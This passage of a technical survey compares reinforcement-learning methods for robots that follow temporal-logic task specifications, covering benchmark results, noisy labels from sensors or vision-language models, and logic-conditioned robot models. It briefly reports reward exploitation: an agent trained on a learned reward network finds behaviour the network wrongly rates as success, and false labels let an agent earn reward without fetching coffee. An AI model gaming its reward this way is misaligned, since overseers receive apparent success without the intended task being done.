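The other environment was a warehouse with crates, vases, two regions and a door. A robot in region A with a crate and a vase makes three propositions true at once. GenZ-LTL could not use its simplified observations there, because the sensors for objects and regions have different forms. On the five formulas with the most complicated combinations, StructLTL averaged 92 percent, DeepLTL 60 percent and GenZ-LTL 61 percent. But on "visit region A without picking anything up, then the door, then region B", StructLTL scored 80 percent, below DeepLTL's 88 and GenZ-LTL's 93.

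The warehouse formulas also show how awkward a simple request can become. No proposition stands for putting something down, so "put a vase down in region A" has to be

F(vase ∧ A ∧ (A U (¬vase ∧ A))),

where "vase" means that the robot is carrying one. The robot must be in region A with a vase and stay there until it is in region A without one. An author who wrote F(vase ∧ A) ∧ F(¬vase ∧ A) instead would accept a robot that visits region A empty-handed and comes back later with a vase it never puts down.

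### What counts as an unseen task

These experiments also tested new formulas with the same propositions and kind of environment as in training, although the letters, zones or objects usually had new random positions in each run. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe their result as generalisation to new formulas over a fixed set of propositions. In an appendix, they report preliminary success with new propositions, using features to describe each one, and say that this needs more work. PlatoLTL, a method from 2026, also addresses generalisation to new propositions.

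Even within these limits, test formulas are new in different ways. LTL2Action drew its ordinary test formulas from the same random generator as its training formulas, and most were new only because the generator can produce so many. Its longer and wider test formulas were certain to be new. DeepLTL and StructLTL are trained without formulas, so every formula is new to them, but the steps they extract from it are mostly of a kind they have practised.

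Jackermeier and colleagues tested agents on tasks whose steps were new as well. They trained the agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then gave them tasks with conditions that joined three. When the robot had to be in a certain place with both a crate and a vase, StructLTL succeeded in 95 to 97 percent of runs and DeepLTL in 70 to 78 percent. When the robot also had to put both objects down there, StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 96 percent and DeepLTL in 4 to 12 percent.

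An agent can also fail on a proposition it has practised. Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of regions in the flat world from 8 to 20 and found that success generally fell and varied more from one trained agent to the next. They explain that some agents never learn to reach one of the regions, and so fail every task that requires it. This gap can't be seen in the formula, but running the agent on F p for each proposition p would reveal it before anyone relied on a longer formula.

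## Benchmarks that compare the methods under equal conditions

DeepLTL succeeded in 99 percent of runs in the letter grid when its own developers tested it. In tests by GenZ-LTL's developers, it succeeded in 87 percent of runs on simpler formulas and 76 percent on harder ones. Both results may be correct, since the teams used different formulas and different rules for choosing actions. Each team also trained only five agents per method. New methods have mostly outperformed others in their own developers' tests, but those tests can't show how much of the advantage comes from the method and how much from the choice of environment, formulas and code.

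Two benchmarks from 2026 try to compare the methods more fairly, though neither team is neutral. Guo and colleagues, who released SpecRLBench in April, also developed GenZ-LTL. Jackermeier and colleagues, who released Jaxolotl in September, had worked on DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL.

### SpecRLBench

SpecRLBench has 19 variants of three environments: the letter grid, the floor with coloured zones, and a simulated robot arm that must move its gripper through coloured regions in the air. Guo and colleagues used the published code of five methods, gave them all action networks of the same size, and trained each for 15 million steps. They trained five agents per method and ran each agent 100 times.

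Each cell in the table gives two success rates, in percent. The first is for formulas like those in training, which take two or three steps, and the second is for unfamiliar formulas with five steps.

| Method | Letters | Zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59, 1 | 58, 4 | 37, 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76, 66 | 85, 63 | 90, 82 |
| RAD embeddings | 91, 79 | 92, 69 | 96, 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83, 70 | 84, 71 | 98, 95 |
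| GenZ-LTL | 98, 94 | 98, 96 | 100, 100 |

LTL2Action, which takes the formula's syntax tree as input, almost never satisfied an unfamiliar formula. GenZ-LTL's performance dropped very little, because it receives one subgoal at a time and a longer formula only adds more subgoals of a kind it was trained on.

In a further test in the letter grid, Guo and colleagues lengthened sequences from two steps to ten, and LTL2Action, RAD embeddings and DeepLTL succeeded less often. They also added alternatives, as in "reach a or b" instead of "reach a". This makes a task easier, since any run that satisfied the old formula also satisfies the new one, yet LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often, apparently because their networks had trouble with the unfamiliar input. When the researchers instead added letters to avoid, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often, and the other methods broke many more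 rules.

Violations were most common on tasks that never end. In one family of these tasks, the agent must keep visiting five letters and never touch six others. GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter in 56 percent of runs, DeepLTL in 37 percent and GenZ-LTL in 3 percent. Guo and colleagues blame the fixed thresholds that GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use to decide what to avoid, because a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

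But a method can have a low violation rate and still fail to do the task. When the robot arm had to reach a region and stay there, GenZ-LTL never broke a rule, but it averaged only one visit to an accepting state per run. In the zones, where each step spent in the right place counts as a visit, it averaged about 8,000. None of the three methods seems to have learned to hold the arm still.

Success fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues replaced a simple point-like robot with a car and then a four-legged robot, and when they replaced distance readings with images from a camera on the robot. The same happened when the zones moved, when the agent could see only part of the letter grid, and when the formula applied to the whole arm as well as the gripper.

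The last test put two robots on the same floor, using policies trained only with a single robot. A central program tracked the formula and assigned each robot its part. When the robots had separate tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 percent of runs, DeepLTL in 63 percent and GCRL-LTL in 60 percent. When both had to be in certain zones at the same time, the rates were 69, 51 and 44 percent. GenZ-LTL broke a rule in only 1 percent of these joint runs, so nearly all its failures came from running out of time. The robots could not tell each other to wait, and the test ignored collisions.

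SpecRLBench gives all the methods the same tasks, but each method still runs in its own code, with its own way of training and choosing actions. GenZ-LTL also has the advantage of observation reduction, which the other methods lack. This step discards colour names and keeps only what to reach and what to avoid. The results don't show how much of GenZ-LTL's lead comes from this step.

### Jaxolotl

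Jackermeier and colleagues rewrote six methods in a shared program that runs on a graphics processor. Training ten GenZ-LTL agents took 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours with the original code. The new versions' success rates on a set of zone formulas from earlier work were within 1.1 percentage points of the originals'.

The speed made it practical to train ten agents per method and run each 512 times per formula. The number of agents matters more than the number of runs, because two agents trained in the same way can turn out very differently. Jackermeier and colleagues average each agent's scores over all the formulas and calculate a 95 percent margin of

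± t × s/√n,

where n is the number of agents, s is the spread of their averages, and t is a constant from standard tables. For five agents t is 2.78 and the margin is 1.24s. For ten agents t is 2.26 and the margin is 0.72s, a little over half as wide.

The table gives success rates in percent on tasks that end, with ten formulas per environment. The margins in the first two columns are 3 points or less. The arm has eight coloured regions to reach or avoid, and the warehouse has crates and vases to carry. A dash means the method can't be used there.

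| Method | Letters | Zones | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42 | 43 | 4 ± 1 | 34 ± 9 |
| GCRL-LTL | 94 | 93 | 55 ± 27 | – |
| DeepLTL | 87 | 92 | 51 ± 17 | 80 ± 9 |
| SemLTL | 79 | 83 | 51 ± 5 | 83 ± 4 |
| StructLTL | 90 | 95 | 94 ± 0 | 96 ± 1 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 99 | 100 | 100 ± 0 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 93 | 96 | 45 ± 22 | 84 ± 12 |

On the robot arm, GenZ-LTL drops from 100 to 45 percent without observation reduction, a preprocessing step that someone has to design for each environment. Its lead there therefore comes from this step and not from its handling of subgoals or safety. StructLTL is the only method that does well on the arm with full observations. The error margins of GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL overlap too much to rank them.

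GCRL-LTL, from 2023, does better than its reputation suggests. It beats DeepLTL in the letter grid, whereas in the DeepLTL paper, DeepLTL scored 99 percent there and GCRL-LTL 94. Conditions weren't quite equal, since GCRL-LTL needs a fixed set of actions and ran in simplified versions of the zones and arm environments. That can't explain its result in the letter grid, which has only four actions.

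Results on individual letter-grid formulas help explain DeepLTL's lower score. It almost always succeeded in visiting eight letters in a given order, but when it had only four letters to visit and could never touch two others, it succeeded in 73 percent of runs. LTL2Action's success rate fell from 90 percent on the first formula to 2 percent on the second. These methods seem to have more trouble with prohibitions that last for the whole run than with long sequences.

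For tasks that never end, the best method depends on the task. With reduced observations, GenZ-LTL completed 35 rounds per run on the arm, compared with 15 for StructLTL. On "reach this colour and stay there" tasks in the zones, StructLTL averaged 573 and GenZ-LTL averaged 492. GCRL-LTL averaged only 30, probably because its policy is trained to reach colours but not to stay in them.

### Two tests of looking ahead

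These averages reveal little about myopia, because in most of the environments an agent can recover from a bad first choice. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore built a test in which the agent can't recover. Its first move takes it onto one of two one-way conveyor belts, one leading to room A and the other to room B. Its task is to visit a series of k places in order. All but the last lie along both belts. The last is equally likely to be a, which is only in room A, or b, which is only in room B.

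For any k above 1, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, the same rate as an agent that always takes the same belt. GCRL-LTL plans the whole series of places but passes only the first to its policy, and both belts lead there. The methods whose policies read the whole task generally kept a high success rate, even when the place that determined the correct belt was 32 steps into the series.

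In that test, the agent never has to search. In the harder version from the SemLTL experiments, it has to find the belts and then each place in the room, and it gets no reward until it has visited all k in order. If an untrained agent wandered to the right next place one time in four, it would finish a series of four places about once in 256 attempts and a series of eight about once in 65,000. In this version, the methods that read the whole task also did much worse as k grew. Some agents learned the task perfectly, some always went to the same room, and the rest never learned to earn any reward, so the average success rate may not match any individual agent's. Starting with easier tasks didn't help, because many agents failed even those.

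The other test comes from StructLTL's own experiments, in which entering a purple zone removes all the green ones. One of the formulas is F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, which means "visit all four colours in any order". Of the 24 possible orders, the 12 that put purple before green make the task impossible. The success rates over ten formulas were as follows.

| Method | Success rate | What the policy reads |
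|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 92.7% | whole task |
| DeepLTL | 83.6% | whole task |
| GenZ-LTL | 70.0% | current subgoal |
| SemLTL | 67.5% | whole task |
| GCRL-LTL | 66.9% | current subgoal |
| LTL2Action | 44.2% | whole task |

SemLTL's policy receives information about later subgoals but did no better here than the two myopic methods. The formula includes green as a later subgoal but doesn't encode the fact that purple removes green. The agent has to learn this from experience by losing the green zones, and then connect the loss with the part of its input that describes later steps. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that giving a policy the whole task doesn't ensure that it will plan ahead. A user who needs an agent to plan ahead has to test it in an environment where planning ahead matters.

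Observation reduction can make the problem worse. If a robot is heading for yellow and the formula doesn't forbid purple, the reduced observations leave out the purple zones, so the robot can drive through one without detecting it.

### Adding more propositions

A robot in a real building would need far more than four colours or twelve letters. To test the effect of a larger vocabulary, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on the robot arm with increasing numbers of coloured regions. They tested all the agents on the same formulas, which name only the first eight colours, so any drop in success came from training with more colours.

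As the number of colours increased, every method got worse except GenZ-LTL with reduced observations. StructLTL was the best of the others up to nine colours, but its performance then fell sharply. By eleven colours, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success.

Jackermeier and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of connecting each name with the right part of the observations. An agent has to learn separately which readings belong to "orange" and which to "cyan", and each new colour adds readings that are irrelevant most of the time. A policy that takes the whole task as input must also handle many more sequences. If a subgoal names one colour to reach and any set of the others to avoid, eight colours give 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 subgoals and eleven give 11 × 2¹⁰ = 11,264. The number of possible sequences of three subgoals rises from about 1 billion to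 about 1.4 trillion.

GenZ-LTL avoids both problems because its policy never learns the colours. But observation reduction can't be used in some environments, such as the warehouse. No method in the benchmark can both look ahead and handle many propositions without preprocessing designed for the environment.

### Propositions with parameters

In the methods above, a proposition is an arbitrary name, so an agent trained on "at blue" and "at green" can't generalize to "at turquoise", although turquoise lies between them. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names with predicates, which are statements with blanks to fill in. The predicate at(r, g, b) means "the robot is in a zone with this mixture of red, green and blue". "At blue" becomes at(0, 0, 1), and "at turquoise" might be at(0.2, 0.9, 0.8). Once the blanks are filled, the statement is true or false like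 any other proposition, so the same formulas, automata and checks still work.

The policy needs a list of numbers to represent each proposition. PlatoLTL learns one list for the predicate "at" and passes the three colour values through a small network to get a second. Another small network combines the two lists. Similar colours can then produce similar lists, and practice with one colour helps with the others. The rest of the policy works as in StructLTL.

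This doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. An arm that moves at random will almost never pick up the right cube and bring it to a given position at a given angle. Cloete and colleagues therefore add a reward for getting closer. They define a potential Φ, a score that rises as the agent nears what it should reach and falls as it nears what it should avoid. At every step the agent receives an additional

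γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation).

Over a whole run, each potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so they cancel and leave only minus the potential at the start, provided that the potential counts as zero when the run ends. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change. In the first section, the coffee robot could collect the point for each cup repeatedly. But under this rule, it loses as much reward by stepping away from the machine as it gained by stepping towards it, after allowing for the discount.

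The designer supplies a rough measure of closeness for each predicate, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube. If the score for "holding the cube and at the shelf" is the worse of the two measures, the gripper moves to a point between the cube and the shelf, where neither predicate is true. Cloete and colleagues therefore let the designer mark "holding" as lasting while the arm moves. With this mark, the score depends only on grasping the cube until the arm holds it, and then only on reaching the shelf.

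PlatoLTL was tested in four simulated environments, with ten agents per method, against three other ways of giving StructLTL the parameters. One of these divides the possible values into hundreds or thousands of groups, each with its own name.

- **Four-legged robot among zones of any colour.** PlatoLTL succeeded in 95 to 99.7 percent of runs, depending on the formula, without the added reward.
- **Grid with a radiation field, where propositions name coordinates.** The range was 86 to 99.9 percent, again without the added reward. Dividing the values into names came closest here, because each name matched one square.
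- **Two drones that must reach positions in the air, sometimes at the same time.** With the added reward, PlatoLTL reached 84 to 96 percent. Without it, the agents were still improving when training ended.
- **Robot arm that picks up and places coloured cubes.** The added reward raised success from almost zero to between 76 and 97 percent.

The other three approaches generally did much worse. The comparison leaves out GenZ-LTL's observation reduction because it can't be applied in these environments, so PlatoLTL has not been compared with the method that handled extra colours best in Jaxolotl.

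PlatoLTL can handle a new colour or position, but not a new kind of fact, such as the robot's speed, unless training included a predicate for it. A predicate's parameters also help only if small changes in their values make small or regular changes in what counts as true. If the predicate were "at object number n", learning about objects 6 and 8 would not help the agent with object 7.

### What the benchmarks take for granted

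All the methods in these benchmarks receive correct labels, because the labelling function reads the exact positions of the robot and the zones from the simulator. Even in the SpecRLBench tests with camera images, only the policy uses pixels, while the automaton still gets its labels from the simulator. A success rate of 95 percent therefore doesn't account for errors in detecting whether the robot has reached the blue zone.

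The benchmarks also can't detect a formula that specifies the wrong task, because they judge a run's success by the formula, not by what a user wanted. Cloete and colleagues remark in an appendix that it is often hard to write an LTL formula that matches the desired outcome, because people leave out constraints and special cases that are implicit in ordinary language. Their remark is anecdotal, and none of the experiments measures this difficulty.

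In SpecRLBench, each of the three "response" tasks for the zones is equivalent to the corresponding "recurrence" task, although the benchmark treats the two as separate kinds of behaviour. For example, one response task is G F blue ∧ G(blue → F green), and the corresponding recurrence task is G F blue ∧ G F green, both with the same two colours forbidden. If the robot visits blue infinitely often and green always follows, it also visits green infinitely often. Conversely, if it visits green infinitely often, green always follows blue. The violation rates for the two kinds of task differ by no more than two percentage points.

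Jaxolotl contains a similar pair of equivalent formulas, G F red ∧ G F yellow ∧ G F green and G(red → F yellow) ∧ G F red ∧ G F green. GenZ-LTL completed more rounds than GCRL-LTL on the first (6.7 against 6.0) but fewer on the second (5.1 against 6.9). The score counts rounds of the automaton, and a program can build different automata from equivalent formulas, so rewording the task changed which method scored higher.

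## Tests with camera images and large pretrained robot models

Nearly all the simulation experiments so far gave the agent correct labels. A robot with a camera has to work out from its images whether it is at the coffee machine, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### What one false label does

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through the example of an office with 108 squares, two coffee machines, and a coffee sensor that is right 99 percent of the time, both at a machine and away from one. If the robot takes 10,800 steps, spread evenly over the squares, it is at a coffee machine for 200 of them, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. The sensor also fires on 1 percent of the other 10,600 steps, which makes 106 false alarms. So only 198 of its 304 reports of coffee, or 65 percent, are true.

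In the coffee task, a single false alarm moves the reward machine from Start to Carrying, and the policy, which takes the machine's state as input, sends the robot to the office without coffee. When the robot arrives, the machine moves to Done and gives a reward of 1, and a monitor that uses the same labels records a success. If this happens during training, the agent also learns that it can earn the reward without getting coffee. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per step, a robot that takes 20 steps to reach the coffee machine has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

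A missed label does less harm than a false alarm. If the sensor fails to fire at the coffee machine, the reward machine stays in Start, and the robot can correct this by staying a moment longer or coming back. A false alarm moves the reward machine to Carrying, and nothing the robot sees later can undo this because no label leads from Carrying back to Start.

### Learning the propositions from rewards

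In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained a proposition recognizer together with a policy for many tasks. The policy works like LTL2Action, which rewrites the formula after each step to describe what remains to be done. The recognizer is a neural network that takes an image and gives a probability for each proposition. The program treats the most probable proposition as true and rewrites the formula accordingly.

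The recognizer learns which propositions are true in each image from the rewards, without labels. The reward is 1 when a run satisfies its formula, −1 when it violates it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to reach an egg, then a pickaxe, then a door, without touching lava, and the run earns a reward of 1. Its images must then show the robot at the egg, the pickaxe and the door in that order. The training program passes the recognizer's probabilities through the formula's automaton to predict a reward for each step, then adjusts the recognizer to bring the predictions closer to the real rewards.

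A recognizer trained on a single task can learn the wrong labels and still predict every reward correctly. For example, if the task is to visit the egg and the apple in either order, swapping the two labels doesn't change the predicted rewards. The swapped labels would give wrong predictions on a second task that mentions only the egg. Pannacci and colleagues trained on 10,000 task formulas, and this variety made up for most steps earning no reward.

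They tested the agents in a Minecraft-like grid with randomly placed items and on a flat floor with coloured zones. The table gives the average reward, where 1 means every run succeeded. It compares their method with the networks that Kuo and colleagues wired in the shape of the formula, which also need no labels, and with LTL2Action, which was given correct labels.

| Tasks | Learned recognizer | Kuo and colleagues | Correct labels |
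|---|---|---|---|
| Items, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Items, longer sequences, one item always forbidden | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| Zones, more parallel sequences than in training | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| Zones, one zone always forbidden | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |

In the grid, the recognizer became accurate within a million frames, about 5 percent of the training run, and having to learn it barely affected the agent's performance. All the methods failed in the last row, including the one given correct labels. The recognizer was more than 95 percent accurate there too, so the difficulty was learning to steer around the forbidden zone.

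These agents attempt new formulas zero-shot, but only formulas built from the propositions they were trained on. Pannacci and colleagues also assume that exactly one proposition is true at a time. In the experiments, the simulator set the rewards by using the true labels to check whether each training run had satisfied its formula. With a real robot, a person or some other reliable judge would have to do this. Judging the outcome of a run takes much less work than labelling every image in it, but training took millions of frames, so there would be many runs to judge.

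### Learning the propositions from labelled recordings

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to label new observations, using recordings in which every step is already correctly labelled with the propositions that are true. The agent can then practise any task given as a reward machine built from the same propositions, using the classifier's labels to run the machine and work out its own rewards. Nobody has to write a reward function or a labelling function for the new task, but the agent has to train a new policy from scratch for each reward machine.

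One of the test environments has a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. The researchers recorded the arm while steering it through general movements such as opening drawers and lifting boxes, and it never touched more than one box per recording. An arm that moves at random will hardly ever lift a box, so the agent needs some reward for getting closer to the goal. It learns two value functions per proposition from the recordings, one for making the proposition true and one for making it false. A program combines these functions for each arrow of the reward machine, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or".

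With this help, the agent learned to pick up all three boxes in a given order, although no recording showed this task. When the task was to hold up the red box for as long as possible, it scored 1,538 on average, compared with 736 in the best recording. It revealed and lifted the green box in 61 percent of runs. Without the reward for getting closer, it scored zero on all three tasks.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task, without a reward machine. In the arm environment, an agent trained on this network's predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels. It had found behaviour that the network wrongly rated as success. A classifier for simple facts such as "the red box is lifted" proved much harder to exploit, but its errors can still mislead the agent, which treats every label as correct. Li and colleagues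 also point out that a formal language is unambiguous only once the meaning of its propositions is settled.

### Keeping a probability for each machine state

RM-VLM, the method of Parac, Ardon and colleagues, uses a vision-language model as the labelling function. A vision-language model is a large neural network trained on images and text. It can answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?" about an image from an environment absent from its training data. Because its answers are sometimes wrong, RM-VLM keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the reward machine, instead of assuming a single state. This idea comes from two earlier papers, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024).

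Let b(u) be the current probability that the machine is in state u, and let ℓ be the label that the vision-language model reports. The new probability of each state u′ is proportional to

Σᵤ b(u) × Σ_L P(L | u) × [δ(u, L) = u′] × P(ℓ | L).

Here L runs over the possible true labels, and P(L | u) is the probability of L when the machine is in state u. The bracket is 1 if L moves the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. P(ℓ | L) is the probability that the model outputs ℓ when the true label is L, which follows from how often it detects each proposition correctly and how often it raises a false alarm. The program then divides the results by their sum so they add up to 1.

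In the office with two coffee machines and the 99 percent sensor, suppose the reward machine is certainly in Start when the sensor fires. The robot is really at a coffee machine with probability 2/108, or about 0.0185.

- Carrying gets 0.0185 × 0.99 = 0.0183.
- Start gets 0.9815 × 0.01 = 0.0098.

Dividing by the sum gives 0.65 for Carrying and 0.35 for Start. Suppose the robot then goes to the office and an equally accurate sensor reports the office. There is only one office square, so this report is true with probability 0.48, and the probability of Done is 0.65 × 0.48, or about 0.31. RM-VLM sets the reward to the change in the expected total reward, so the robot gets about 0.31 for this delivery. It would get 1 from a reward machine that treated every label as true.

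If the robot had stayed in place and the coffee sensor had fired a second time, the probability of Carrying would have risen from 0.65 to 0.88. That increase is reasonable if the errors at different steps are independent. But if the model mistakes a particular printer for a coffee machine in every image, the probability will rise just as fast.

The term P(L | u) can also encode facts about the world. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, "the drawer is open" has probability zero in every state where the drawer is still locked, so a false report that it is open has no effect there.

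Parac and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, in a 3D world seen from the agent's viewpoint, and with a simulated arm that handles a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. The table shows the arm's success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Every label trusted | Belief without facts about the scene | Belief with facts about the scene | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
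| Open drawer and window | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Close both and lock both | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |

Keeping probabilities did not help by itself. The whole improvement came from the facts about the scene. For these experiments, experts wrote those facts, the propositions and the reward machines. Even with the facts, the agent failed in nearly half its runs when it had to close and lock everything. This was the only task that required the model to recognize a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably.

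In the other two environments, the labels were accurate enough that all four versions did about equally well. To test the effect of errors, the researchers flipped 2 percent of the labels at random in the grid. On two of the tasks, the agents that trusted every label then succeeded in 55 and 70 percent of runs, while those with the full belief succeeded in 79 and 85 percent.

Asking the vision-language model about one fact at a time also worked far better than asking whether the whole task was complete. Agents trained on its answers about the whole task put the cube in the drawer in 2 percent of runs.

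The agent needs more training for each new task, but it can learn from the same fixed set of recordings without further use of the robot. A program recalculates the beliefs and rewards in the recordings for each new reward machine. Someone still has to label a small set of recordings correctly, because the belief update needs the model's error rates. Zero-shot execution with learned labels has so far worked only with the simple two-dimensional images that Pannacci and colleagues used.

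### A score for how well a run meets a requirement

Other researchers start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. The model is trained first on images and text, then on recordings of robots performing tasks. It learns mostly by imitation, without a reward. It also has no labelling function, so researchers have to give it a formula in some other way.

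Most of this work uses signal temporal logic (STL) and its robustness score, the margin by which a run satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). A formula's score is computed from the scores of its parts.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| measured value ≥ c | the value minus c |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
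| φ eventually, within a time window | the highest score of φ in the window |
| φ always, within a time window | the lowest score of φ in the window |

"Until" combines these rules. Each moment in the window gets the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score before it. The score of "φ until ψ" is the highest of these values.

Suppose a drone must fly at least 2 metres forward within ten seconds and stay below 3 metres throughout. If it flies 2.6 metres forward and never rises above 2.8 metres, the two parts score 0.6 and 0.2, and the formula takes the lower score, 0.2. If it reaches a maximum height of 3.5 metres, the formula scores −0.5, even if it flies more than 2 metres forward. The score gives more information than a yes or no, but the numbers being compared may have different units. In a requirement about both distance and speed, measuring distance in centimetres instead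 of metres can change which part determines the score.

### Adding a requirement to an instruction

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the instruction in ordinary language and adds an STL formula for requirements the instruction leaves out. The instruction might tell a drone to circle a table, while the formula sets a minimum distance from the table or a deadline for returning. The system builds on π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model.

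An encoder first turns the formula into numbers. It represents the formula as a graph with a node for each operator and each comparison. Each node records its type and any time window, and comparison nodes also record the measured quantity and the threshold. The encoder passes information from the parts of the formula up to the whole, then averages over all nodes to represent the formula. To teach the encoder what formulas mean, the researchers trained it together with a second network, which read recorded flights, to predict each flight's robustness score. They then discarded the second network. The model receives the encoder's output along with the images and the instruction.

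The model then learns to use this new input in two stages.

1. **Imitation.** The researchers recorded 3,000 flights and had a program check which of them satisfied which formulas. The model learned to imitate a flight when given a formula that the flight satisfied.
2. **Preference.** The researchers paired flights with the same instruction, the same formula and similar starting points, one of which satisfied the formula while the other clearly violated it. From about 13,500 such pairs, the model learned to favour the satisfying flight. An extra penalty applied if it became worse at reproducing that flight than it had been after the first stage.

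The model was tested in simulated warehouses on six tasks that involved reaching places in a given order. Some test formulas came from the training data, some had structures from the training data but new numbers, and some had structures that were not in the training data. Each table cell gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that completed the instruction.

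| Method | Seen formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never receives the formula | 41.3, 90.5 | 50.0, 93.9 | 56.8, 89.3 |
| Imitation only | 61.7, 87.2 | 59.5, 91.2 | 64.5, 85.2 |
| Training directly on the score | 78.8, 45.0 | 72.1, 47.4 | 81.8, 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0, 89.0 | 74.8, 92.2 | 82.0, 87.5 |

Logic-VLA satisfied the formula 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the model that never received it, and completed the instruction at most 1.8 points less often. Training directly on the robustness score improved satisfaction by similar amounts, but the drone completed only about half as many tasks. That method always rewards a higher score, so the model kept widening its safety margins after it had met the requirement, which interfered with completing the instruction.

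The first row shows that many of the formulas were easy to satisfy by accident. Wang and colleagues also report the two success rates separately. 82 percent of flights satisfied the formula and 89 percent completed the instruction, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 71 to 82 percent. One flight in four or five still broke a requirement, which is a lot for requirements meant to express safety.

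The tests used a narrow range of formulas, in which every comparison concerned the drone's position and "eventually" and "always" were combined with "and" and "or". The encoder has no node for "until", which the coffee formula needs. The simulator also moved the drone directly to the positions the model chose, which is easier than flying it there.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the formula to the instruction as text, with the same two training stages. On formulas from training, this version reached 66.5 percent, compared with 82.0 percent with the encoder. On formulas with new numbers, the gap was smaller, with 70.1 percent for the text version and 74.8 percent for the encoder.

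Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found Logic-VLA hard to transfer. In *GraF-VTA*, they adapted it to a simulated car that had to satisfy an STL formula. It succeeded on 1.6 percent of 128 tasks at the first attempt and on 27 percent when given 1,024 attempts at each, compared with 17 and 64 percent for their own method. Because they made the adaptation themselves and had an interest in the outcome, the results are weak evidence of how good Logic-VLA could be on such tasks. But they do suggest that the drone results depend on the setting.

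### Replacing the instruction with a formula

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, go further and remove the natural-language instruction. Their model, TL-VLA, receives only camera images, the robot's joint positions and a temporal logic formula encoded as a graph. The formula's propositions describe relations between objects, such as "the cup is on the tray" or "the drawer is closed".

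The model is based on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model trained on a great deal of ordinary language but few formulas represented as graphs. The researchers therefore trained it further on robot recordings before it learned the test tasks. It learned to predict the robot's movements from the formula and the images. It also learned to match part of the formula's encoding to a separate language model's representation of an ordinary instruction for the same task, so that this part captured the instruction's meaning. Another part of the encoding kept the formula's structure.

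One test used CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm has to complete five short tasks in a row in an environment it hasn't seen. The average chain length is the mean number of tasks the arm completes before its first failure, over 1,000 sequences.

| Extra training before the test tasks | Task given as | Average chain length | All five tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary language | 3.485 | 48.6% |
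| None | Formula | 2.685 | 30.8% |
| Robot movements only | Ordinary language | 3.610 | 53.5% |
| Robot movements only | Formula | 3.578 | 54.5% |
| Robot movements and meaning of formulas | Formula | 3.800 | 62.3% |

Without extra training, the robot performed considerably worse when given a formula instead of an instruction in ordinary language. After the model was trained on robot movements, it performed about equally well with either. It performed better with formulas only after it had also been trained on what they mean. A network needs this training to benefit from a formula's precision, but an automaton program follows any well-formed formula correctly without it.

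CALVIN also provides little evidence about complicated formulas, because the model receives only one short task at a time, and a program gives it the next one when the robot succeeds. In the second test, the model controlling a simulated Panda arm received whole formulas, with deadlines, obstacles and sometimes several goals. None of the 128 formulas had appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of formulas for which at least one of the model's attempts succeeded.

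| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, no extra training | 4.2 | 21.4 | 37.0 |
| Formula, no extra training | 14.8 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Formula, full extra training | 18.8 | 43.8 | 59.6 |

Formulas worked better than ordinary language here, even without extra training. With 256 attempts, all three models completed every task with a single goal, so they differed only on the other tasks. When the goals had a fixed order, the fully trained model succeeded 87 percent of the time and the language model 59 percent. When only some of the goals had a fixed order, the figures were 53 and 26 percent.

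Allowing 256 attempts makes these results look better than they are, because a program checked every attempt afterwards and counted the task as a success if any of them satisfied the formula. A robot that acts only once would have the success rate in the first column, where even the best model fails more than 80% of the time.

Liu and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so their margins of error account for the limited number of test runs but not for variation between training runs. On CALVIN, the score rose from 3.578 to 3.800, and the margin of error puts the gain between 0.06 and 0.38. In the Jaxolotl benchmark, agents that differed only in their random seed often varied far more than the methods did, so training a second TL-VLA policy could well reduce or erase this gain. All the tests were in simulation.

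### Tracking progress inside or outside the network

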